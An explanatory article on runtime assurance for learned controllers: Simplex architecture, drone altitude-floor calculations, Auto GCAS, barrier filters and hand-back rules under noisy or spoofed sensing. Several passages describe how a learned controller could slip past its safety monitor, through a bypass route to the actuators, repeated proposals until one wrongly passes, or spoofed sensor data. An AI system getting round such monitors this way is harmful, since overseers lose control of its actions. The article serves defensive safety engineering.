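# Fixed safety limits and fallback actions for learned controllers with unreliable sensing

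## What are safety envelopes and fallback actions, and why put them around a learned controller?

A safety envelope is the set of conditions, such as altitude, speed, position or separation from other traffic, within which a machine may operate. A fallback action is a predetermined response, such as climbing, stopping or landing, that takes over when the machine is about to leave the envelope. Engineers put both around controllers whose behaviour they cannot fully establish in advance. Increasingly, these are learned controllers, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from written rules. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a component monitors the untrusted controller during operation and overrides it before the machine leaves the envelope.

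A neural network might steer a delivery drone using camera images. If the drone flies into fog, which hardly appeared in the training images, the network may respond with a command to descend. A short piece of ordinary code runs alongside the network and enforces one rule, that the drone may not go below 30 metres above the ground. This code reads the height from an altimeter and doesn't use the camera. As the drone sinks towards 30 metres, the code disconnects the network from the motors and commands a climb. This works even if nobody knows why the network commanded a descent, but the altimeter has to be right.

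### The four parts and what each of them measures

Like most designs of this kind, the drone has a learned controller, a monitor, a fallback action and a switch. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write this arrangement as a function. The main controller proposes an input u_des. The safeguard takes u_des and the vehicle's state x, and outputs u_act, the input that reaches the motors. When the vehicle is well inside the envelope, u_act equals u_des. The function assumes that x is the true position, speed and attitude, but the drone has only an estimate that software calculates from sensor readings, and this can differ from the true state.

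The learned controller usually has the richest input, such as camera images. The monitor reads the state estimate, and sometimes the proposed command, and has to intervene before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore keeps the system within a smaller region, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback action can still keep the system safe. The monitor also works from samples with gaps between them. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check a drone that follows another drone, and the proof required an upper limit on the time between sensor samples.

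Fallback actions need measurements too, as an example with a human pilot shows. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Rolling level depends on measuring which way is up, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the inertial navigation system failed, the same manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

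The switch acts on the monitor's output, and its designer must also decide when to return control to the main controller. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other designs replace the all-or-nothing switch with a safety filter, which changes the proposed command as little as possible. Barrier functions do this for continuous commands, and shields do it for discrete choices.

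Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built all four parts into a small wheeled rover and sent it down a laboratory corridor. A lidar, which uses laser pulses, measured the free distance ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. A network trained in simulation used these distances to calculate a speed and a turning rate. The rover also had a camera to recognise a QR code at the end of the course, but only the untrusted half of the computer could read the camera's data. The monitor and the fallback used only the lidar, because distance estimates from cameras have larger errors and the lidar data could be processed without a learned component. As obstacles came closer, the safeguard capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

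When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands; the caps cut the speed back, and the rover finished the course. But the network and the monitor relied on the same lidar distances. A software fault in the network could not spread to the monitor, but a common-cause failure, such as the lidar missing a glass door, would have given both wrong distances.

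### The Simplex architecture

The pattern comes from factories and predates the current interest in neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with plants that kept outdated software because any change might halt production. In one anecdote, a research department improved a product's yield on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process.

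The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This helps only against hardware faults, because the copies share the same design errors. It also creates what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Their alternative, Simplex, lets redundant controllers give different outputs as long as each keeps the plant within its safety requirements. A simple, dependable controller can therefore back up a capable one with unknown faults. In their demonstration, a personal computer kept an inverted pendulum balanced while audience members rewrote the control software and were free to introduce bugs.

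In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) worked out the control questions the method raises and applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha published the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, read the article as describing a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

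In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the technique with sorting. A programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct and also has a fast one that nobody can prove correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any. A check then goes through its output once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if time runs out, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

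A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore accepts a command if the resulting state would still be within the region that the simple controller can handle. In Sha's aviation example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable. More recent work, such as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), applies the idea to perception.

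### Retraining without a new safety argument

Safety envelopes and fallback actions are attractive for learned controllers largely because developers retrain networks often, and repeating the safety analysis of a whole aircraft each time would be unworkable. If the safety argument rests on the monitor, the fallback action and the switch, then, according to Hobbs and colleagues, verification does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes.

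This holds only if the learned controller has no other route to the actuators. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), calls this condition "no bypass". A proposed action goes through if it is in the set the safeguard has certified, the fallback engages if it is not, and there is no other channel. The certified set may not depend on anything the controller supplies beyond the record the safeguard already has. Sha and colleagues built in much the same condition in 1995. Their safety unit handled all outside communication for the untrusted units, perhaps including communication with the devices themselves, because otherwise it could not hold them in a safe state. In the rover of Nesti and colleagues, only the protected half of the computer could drive the motors. The network's half could only leave its proposed speeds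 in a memory area for the protected half to read.

Even when that route is closed, a planner that answers each refusal with another proposal may eventually get a dangerous action past the safeguard, though nobody has to intend this. Wan and colleagues consider a safeguard that tests proposals one at a time and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. If every proposal is dangerous and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one is accepted is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty. They propose that the safeguard instead certify a set of actions and bound the probability that the set contains any dangerous one. Retraining the network can then make it perform worse, or trigger the fallback so often that the drone is useless, but it cannot weaken the bound.

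Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. Separating two pieces of software does not make them independent either. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors first among the things that a safety case must still analyse.

### What a fixed rule promises

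The network itself is hard to verify. Even the rover's very small network has about 10,700 adjustable numbers, and none of them specifies what the rover does in front of a glass door. Testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to test, and it is impractical for showing that failures are extremely rare. For the most serious failures, commercial aviation uses a target probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

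Nesti and colleagues give further reasons for treating networks as untrustworthy by default. Real conditions drift away from the training data. Malicious changes to an input, too small for a person to see, can produce a confident wrong output. The hardware that speeds networks up also makes their response times vary. Researchers have proved properties of some networks, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes a similar view of design-time methods in general, arguing that testing and verification each contribute evidence but leave a gap that has to be closed during operation.

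Some researchers do not require the fallback to be simple and proven in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation. They show neural networks preventing collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The designer has one less proof to complete, but safety depends more on the checks, and therefore on the state estimate they start from.

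The 30-metre floor, by contrast, is a single comparison between two numbers. An inspector can read it, test it on either side of the threshold and know what it does with every possible reading. A non-learned rule makes this possible, but it does not guarantee that the reading matches the drone's height. If the altimeter shows 45 metres when the drone is at 20, the code runs as written and lets the descent continue. In 1995, Sha and colleagues explicitly assumed that the states of the plant are observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum on a table. According to Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha in *RSimplex*, physical damage can cause a different problem by changing how the system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer fits.

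Auto GCAS does not activate when a supporting subsystem fails. Its designers ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions, which is sensible when there is a conscious pilot in the cockpit. If the safeguard on the drone in fog turned off in the same way, control would return to the network.

### How sensing degrades

Degraded sensing means measurements that are noisy, biased, delayed, missing or falsified. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

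| Kind | Example on the drone | Effect on the 30-metre floor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Height readings scatter by a metre or two around the true value | The fallback starts slightly early or late; averaging reduces the scatter |
| Bias | Air pressure drops after take-off, and a barometric altimeter reads 20 metres too high | The floor is really at 10 metres; averaging changes nothing |
| Delay | The reading is half a second old during a descent at 4 metres per second | The drone is 2 metres lower than the reading |
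| Loss | The altimeter stops sending readings | The rule has nothing to compare, and the designer must have chosen a response beforehand |
| Falsified signals | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites, and the receiver reports a false height | An attacker controls the size and timing of the error |

Deliberate interference can cause the last two in satellite navigation, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* explains. Jamming drowns the weak satellite signals in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position or reports that none is available. Spoofing supplies misleading signals, so the receiver keeps giving a believable but wrong position. A monitor can start the fallback action when the position is missing, but a spoofed position gives it no reason to do so unless a second source disagrees. Inertial navigation could be that source. It measures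 acceleration and rotation on board to track movement from a known starting point, so it needs no outside signal. However, its small errors accumulate, and the drift may eventually be as large as the error it is meant to expose.

Published guarantees often don't account for unreliable sensing. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and sorted them by type. Of the labels they assigned, 53.8 per cent were for assumptions about models and 8.5 per cent for assumptions about sensing and perception. They concluded that many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing without stating it. Their survey excluded research on security, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) addresses for learned control of mobile-phone networks. That paper finds that earlier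 guarantees for this architecture assume the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random, never caused by an attacker.

A monitor also cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same readings, however well it is designed. Suppose that a drone would produce exactly the same readings at 50 metres as at 5 metres, and that a descent is harmless from 50 metres but fatal from 5. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of wrongly permitting the descent at 5 metres and the probability of needlessly refusing it at 50 metres must add up to at least 1. A safeguard that permits the fatal descent no more than 1 per cent of the time will therefore refuse the harmless one at least 99 per cent of the time, however many such readings it collects.

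## How is a minimum-altitude floor calculated?

If the drone in the fog must never go below 30 metres, a climb command at 30 metres comes too late, because a sinking drone cannot stop at once. A floor therefore consists of the limit and a higher trigger height at which the monitor starts the fallback action.

### From the limit to the trigger height

Take a drone that must keep at least 10 metres between itself and the ground. It estimates its height by measuring its altitude and subtracting the ground elevation on a stored map, and both figures have to count from the same zero level. The trigger height is a sum:

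trigger height = required clearance + altitude error + terrain-map error + descent during the reaction delay + height lost while arresting the descent

The floor is h = c + e_alt + e_map + v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the rate of descent, t is the reaction delay and a is the upward deceleration the motors can produce.

The drone's altitude reading may be up to 8 metres too high, and the real ground may be up to 6 metres higher than the map shows. Either error leaves less room under the drone than the monitor calculates. The reaction delay of 0.5 seconds covers the age of the reading, the wait until the next check, the computing time and the response of the motors. A drone descending at 10 metres per second sinks another 5 metres in that time. The motors then reduce the rate of descent by 5 metres per second every second, so the drone takes two seconds to stop sinking and loses 10 metres at an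 average speed of 5 metres per second. In general, a drone with descent speed v and deceleration a stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it loses v²/(2a) in height.

The sum is 39 metres. In the worst case, the drone is actually at 25 metres when the monitor reads 39. It sinks to 20 metres by the time the motors respond and stops sinking at 10 metres, which is the limit.

| Term | Descent 10 m/s | Descent 20 m/s | Descent 10 m/s, poor altimeter |
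|---|---|---|---|
| Required clearance | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Altitude error | 8 m | 8 m | 30 m |
| Terrain-map error | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Descent during the delay | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| Height lost while arresting the descent | 10 m | 40 m | 10 m |
| Trigger height | 39 m | 74 m | 61 m |

Doubling the rate of descent raises the floor by 35 metres, mostly because the last term depends on the square of the speed. An altitude error raises the floor only by its own size, but descending more slowly does not reduce that amount. With an error of 30 metres, the clearance and the two errors add up to 46 metres, so even a drone that barely sinks needs a higher floor than the 39 metres required in the first case with a fast response.

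The formula also relies on assumptions about the drone. One is that the rate of descent stays constant during the delay, but the untrusted controller still commands the motors for that half second. If it accelerates the drone downwards at 5 metres per second squared, the drone will be descending at 12.5 metres per second when the fallback starts, and the trigger height rises from 39 to about 45 metres. Another assumption is the upward deceleration, which a heavy load or a weak battery can reduce. At half the assumed value, the drone loses 20 metres instead of 10 while it slows down, and the trigger height rises from 39 to 49 metres.

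Aviation rules sometimes use a cruder calculation. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quote a rule for airline autopilots after take-off. With some exceptions, the crew may not use the autopilot below 500 feet or below twice the altitude loss given in the flight manual, whichever is higher. Doubling the loss is easy to check, but it does not account for speed and sensor error separately. The example drone loses 15 metres after the trigger at the lower speed and 50 metres at the higher one, so doubling gives floors of 30 metres, which is too low, and 100 metres, which is higher than necessary.

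### The recoverable set

With perfect sensors and the same delay and motors, the drone can stay above the 10-metre limit if its height is at least 10 + 0.5v + v²/10 metres, where v is its rate of descent in metres per second. This comes to 10 metres in a hover, 25 metres when it is sinking at 10 metres per second and 60 metres at 20. The combinations of height and rate of descent that meet this condition form the drone's recoverable set.

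The limit alone permits many more states than the recoverable set, because it only requires the drone to be above 10 metres now. A drone at 20 metres that is sinking at 10 metres per second meets the limit, but it will sink 5 metres before the motors respond and another 10 while they slow it down, so it will end up at 5 metres. The recoverable set leaves out states like this, in which the fallback can no longer prevent a violation.

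Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle approaching a wall. If it can brake at a rate a and has a distance d left, its highest safe speed is the square root of 2ad. They also stress that the size and shape of the recoverable set depend on the recovery controller. A drone with weak motors might need 35 metres of true height where a stronger one needs 25. A better manoeuvre could still save the aircraft from some states outside the set, but the designer may count only on the manoeuvre that the fallback will fly.

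The manoeuvre must also end somewhere safe, because an aircraft that stops its descent above the limit could still fly into a hill. A multirotor can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path known to be clear.

Designers can calculate the boundary beforehand, as in the drone example, so that the monitor only has to compare the current state with a formula or table. This is very hard for complicated aircraft and terrain, so the monitor can instead simulate the recovery repeatedly during flight and check whether the predicted path stays clear. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions adapt more easily to changed surroundings but become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. The monitor also checks the path only at separate points, which does not prove that the path is clear between them.

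### Flat floors and floors that follow the terrain

The simplest floor is a single altitude for a whole area. Suppose the bottom of a valley is 200 metres above sea level and the ridge beside it is at 500 metres. To clear the ridge by the 39-metre margin, a flat floor has to be at 539 metres, which keeps the drone at least 339 metres above the ground in the valley. A floor that follows the terrain would still be at 539 metres over the ridge but at 239 metres in the valley, which opens up 300 metres of airspace there for a delivery or an inspection.

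A flat floor needs few inputs. A person can look up and check the highest point in the area before the flight, and during the flight the monitor needs only altitude and rate of descent, as long as the drone stays inside the area. A terrain-following floor also needs the drone's horizontal position and a complete map. On a slope that rises 1 metre for every 2 metres of distance, a horizontal error of 20 metres makes the ground height wrong by 10 metres, so the trigger height has to be raised to allow for the error. A wrong position can also make the monitor use the valley's ground height while the drone is over the ridge.

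Rising terrain also changes the calculation. If a drone flies level at 20 metres per second over ground that rises one metre for every two metres travelled, the ground rises towards it at 10 metres per second. The formula then uses the rate at which the drone and the ground below it approach each other in place of the rate of descent, and the trigger height is again 39 metres. After the recovery starts, the drone has to climb at 10 metres per second for as long as the slope continues. If it cannot climb that fast, pulling up is not a sufficient fallback.

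Fighter aircraft can usually escape terrain by climbing. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, slower aircraft with less power climb poorly but can turn tightly, so the project's open-source software chooses between at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* reports tests of versions with three and five paths for heavy aircraft. In 2012, NASA flew a small version on a remotely operated drone, using a smartphone application linked to the autopilot. The drone repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply away from mountainous terrain, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012).

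A fixed floor can also block a safety function. The manual for one Garmin autopilot in the Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft, requires the pilot to disengage it below 200 feet above the ground on approach and below 800 feet at other times. LeClair and colleagues point out that such limits would stop an autopilot from carrying out a last-moment escape near the ground, and they propose an exception for emergency functions.

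### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Auto GCAS, which saved the student pilot over Arizona, is the best-known terrain-following floor in service. Its trigger height changes with the aircraft's speed, angle and surroundings.

The system predicts the aircraft's path from its current position and motion, then looks up the ground elevations along that path in an onboard terrain database. Aviation Today (2018) reports that it uses GPS to track the distance from the ground. *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)* (Hook, Prosser and Skoog, 2017), a patent for NASA's more widely usable version, describes software that then generates an elevation profile of the ground under the path, simulates avoidance manoeuvres ahead of the aircraft and determines whether the aircraft needs one of them. At each moment, the software checks whether a recovery would still clear the ground and how much longer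 the recovery can be delayed.

When the recovery can't be delayed any longer, the autopilot rolls and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. In the student's case, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a website about fighter aviation.

An incident with an F-22, another fighter, shows how large the last term of the floor formula becomes at high speed. EurAsian Times reports that the automatic system took control at 4,520 feet above the sea, when the aircraft was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The lowest point was 1,730 feet, so the recovery used 2,790 feet, or about 850 metres. If the aircraft was moving in the direction of its nose, it was descending at roughly 240 metres per second, and the formula gives an average upward deceleration of about 3.4 g. A drone with the motors of the worked example would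 have needed almost 6 kilometres to stop the same descent.

An automatic ground collision avoidance system deliberately waits before it intervenes. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the operational requirement as both aggressive and timely, meaning that the aircraft makes extremely agile manoeuvres at the last second. Air Force test teams classify risk by the time a pilot has left to react. According to LeClair and colleagues, they usually treat more than 8 seconds as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These figures apply to attentive test crews who have planned the manoeuvre, and LeClair and colleagues note that nobody has validated the associated risks statistically. For an unaware and disoriented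 civilian pilot, they consider it acceptable to intervene with 4 to 10 seconds left.

### Nuisance interventions

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" below "do no harm" and above preventing collisions. The FAA VAIL Project explains that non-interference comes before preventing collisions because pilots turn off an automatic system that constantly interrupts normal flying, and it then can't prevent any collisions. Unneeded pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot and so contribute to an accident.

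Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of ground-collision systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. They wrote that after a decade of work on these systems, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground was still the leading cause of aircraft loss in the US Air Force. LeClair and colleagues report that operators in general aviation also often ignore or disable systems that give too many false alarms.

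A larger safety margin can therefore make people less safe. Suppose a cautious system would prevent 95 per cent of collisions when left on, but its interruptions lead half its users to switch it off. If the users who switch it off face the same risk as those who leave it on, it prevents 47.5 per cent of collisions overall. A system that waits longer and prevents only 85 per cent would save many more people if everybody left it on.

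In the worked example, some of these interruptions occur because the 39-metre trigger height allows for the worst errors in both the altitude and the map. When both are accurate, the drone stops sinking at 24 metres, 14 metres above its limit. With the poor altimeter, it may stop 36 metres above the limit. To the operator, the monitor has interrupted a descent that could have continued. Better sensors and a stronger recovery reduce these unnecessary interruptions without moving the limit. Military experience showed that hard pull-ups let the system wait longer and so cause fewer of them. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, so they can't pull up as hard, but LeClair and colleagues add that early tests on light aircraft suggest a choice of escape paths can make up for much of the difference.

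LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance from an erroneous activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but intervenes unnecessarily, usually too early. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason or results from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain database, and it can put a safe aircraft in danger. They propose separate limits for the two:

| Event | Proposed maximum rate |
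|---|---|
| Nuisance in cruise over mountains, at least 1,000 feet above the ground | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance in continuous flight at the minimum obstacle clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

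The system's overall effect is measured by dividing the collision risk with the system by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it could not have prevented (unpreventable), collisions it tried and failed to prevent (unresolved), and collisions it caused (induced). A ratio below 1 means the system reduces collision risk. For example, if 100 collisions would have occurred without the system and 17 occur with it (10 unpreventable, 5 unresolved and 2 induced), the ratio is 0.17. Induced collisions are included partly because the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed that preventing some crashes is not enough if a safety system can cause others.

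LeClair and colleagues tested the system on a general aviation aircraft in 53 sorties totalling 61.3 hours. It had few nuisance activations and avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours are far too few to confirm a rate of one event in a thousand hours, let alone one in a hundred thousand. The researchers therefore call for large numbers of simulated flights in varied conditions.

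### What Auto GCAS has prevented, and what it has not

The evidence from the F-16 is much stronger. Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main fighter organisation. If the pull-ups were independent and representative trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95 per cent confidence.

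The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and the programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had saved two pilots within four months. The latest official count, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in a 2021 release from the laboratory. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes a higher figure of 15 people, apparently because it includes the pilots in three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center regards all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one definite.

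This disagreement is hard to avoid, because calling an incident a save means judging what would have happened otherwise. In December 2025, the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS lost consciousness, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. He woke up after repeated radio calls from his wingman and landed safely (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026). If an automatic system had pulled up first, the incident might have been recorded as a save.

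AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 accidents involving controlled flight into terrain. The FAA VAIL Project reported that the F-16 had had no such accidents in the more than eight years since the system was installed. Lyons, Ho and colleagues define the category as collisions in which a properly functioning aircraft hits terrain because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses to these accidents. A crash involving an aircraft with a serious fault may fall outside this category. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) describes an aircraft that came down in a field after partly losing electrical power.

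A system like this also cannot prevent some collisions. Pilots approach the ground on purpose when landing, so the design may block interventions while the landing gear is down, and it then cannot prevent a crash. LeClair and colleagues also want the civil version to go into standby when position, altitude or airspeed measurements become too poor. This removes the protection when the pilot may have lost the same information.

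An F-16V disappeared off Taiwan's east coast on the night of 6 January 2026, after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s did not yet have Auto GCAS, partly because their analogue flight controls make it difficult to install. The loss was therefore not a failure of Auto GCAS. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system might not have helped, because it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. If he is right, one fault could have deprived both the pilot and the safeguard of the aircraft's altitude, which would be a common-cause failure.

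The US Navy is also preparing to install the system on its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel plans to add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

All these saves involved human pilots. They are strong evidence that a computer can predict the last safe moment for a recovery and then fly it, and this calculation does not depend on who or what was flying before. They don't show how often a learned controller would approach the boundary, or what it would do after getting control back. A pilot who blacked out usually wakes up, and one who was distracted now knows about the ground. A network that commanded a descent because of fog may receive the same images after the pull-up and command the same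 descent again. Evidence about how learned controllers behave has to come from flights that use them, such as those on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew within altitude limits.

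## How does the envelope decide which commands to let through?

We assume for now that every measurement is perfect, so the monitor always has the drone's true height and speed. It still has to check whether each command would leave the drone in its recoverable set.

The main methods for screening commands are switching to the fallback, filtering continuous commands with a barrier function, and shielding discrete choices.

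### Switching to the fallback

For example, suppose a drone must not go below 40 metres, can slow its descent by 5 metres per second every second, and receives a new command every half second. It is at 70 metres and sinking at 15 metres per second, and the network commands it to keep sinking at that rate. The monitor first calculates that this command would take the drone to 62.5 metres, still sinking at 15 metres per second. It then calculates that the fallback would need another 22.5 metres to stop the descent. The drone would stop at exactly 40 metres, so the monitor lets the command through.

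At the next check, the same command would take the drone down to 55 metres. From there, the fallback could not stop it until 32.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the command. The fallback takes over at 62.5 metres, the last height from which it can succeed.

The result depends on the command as well as the drone's state. If the network had commanded the drone to speed up to 20 metres per second when it was at 70 metres, the drone would have been at 61.25 metres half a second later and would have needed another 40 metres to stop, so the monitor would have handed over control at 70 metres.

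If the monitor simulates the fallback instead of using a precomputed recoverable set, the simulation has to continue until the vehicle reaches a condition known to be safe. The more such conditions the designer has identified, the shorter the simulation can be. In an example by Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft must stay at least 500 metres from the one it is approaching. Some orbits around the target stay at a safe distance without thrust, so the monitor only has to find a path to one of them.

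No switching rule fits every machine. Nesti and colleagues note that designers have to write one for each use. An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with diabetes, shows why. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated one in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Its fallback turns the insulin pump off, but this can't remove insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore has to simulate how the patient's blood glucose would change after a dose, and reject the dose if turning the pump off afterwards would come too late.

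### Testing the fallback's path during operation

It is easy to prove in advance that a fallback works for a drone that brakes in a straight line, but very hard for fifteen aircraft converging on one point. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture replaces this proof with checks during operation.

At each step, the learned controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds further commands that should bring the vehicle to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and accepts it if the vehicle stays within its limits throughout and can safely repeat the last command forever. A drone that has landed can do this, and so can aircraft flying straight away from each other.

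If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command, which comes from the learned controller. If it rejects the sequence, or the calculation takes too long, it carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The monitor starts with a safe sequence. At every step, it either replaces this sequence with another safe one or continues along it, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe. The monitor therefore always has a safe sequence, whatever the two controllers propose. This safety proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller always keeps control if its commands always leave a way to safety, the backup controller always finds such a way, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

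Tests of the method used simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup controller was deliberately not fully trustworthy. It consisted of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance table designed for two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
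|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone turned the aircraft far off their direct routes. Black-Box Simplex let them pass closer together, so it interfered less. In a separate simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle in the same way. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but every robot reached its target without a collision.

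A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor simulating all fifteen in turn would run at less than four times real time. It would cover about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision interval, but the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. A real system would therefore need faster code or several processors. Otherwise, it would often run out of time and use its stored sequence.

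In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan let the main controller take the vehicle outside the region that the backup controller can handle only if it first supplies a series of future commands that leads back into that region. This suits controllers that plan several steps ahead, but a network that outputs only its next command can't supply such a series.

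### Handing control back

Early Simplex systems disabled the main controller after an unsafe command until a person re-enabled it, according to Phan and colleagues. The basic algorithm of Abate and colleagues also leaves the backup controller in charge permanently, but they point out that the system stays safe even if a faulty main controller regains control, because the monitor continues to check its commands. The rule for handing back control therefore mostly affects how useful the machine is, such as whether a drone can complete a delivery after the backup has taken over.

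The simplest rule is to return control to the learned controller as soon as its command would pass the check again. This can make the two controllers alternate several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and give passengers an unpleasant ride.

Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, avoids chatter by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for taking it away. One version requires extra distance from the boundary. Their simulated rover moves at up to 0.8 metres per second and must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five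 control steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so it can't trigger the fallback again immediately.

The other version simulates the network together with the vehicle and returns control only if the fallback would not have to intervene again within a set time. Phan and colleagues used it for the artificial pancreas. It would be much harder to use on the drone in fog, because the computer would have to predict the camera images the network will receive.

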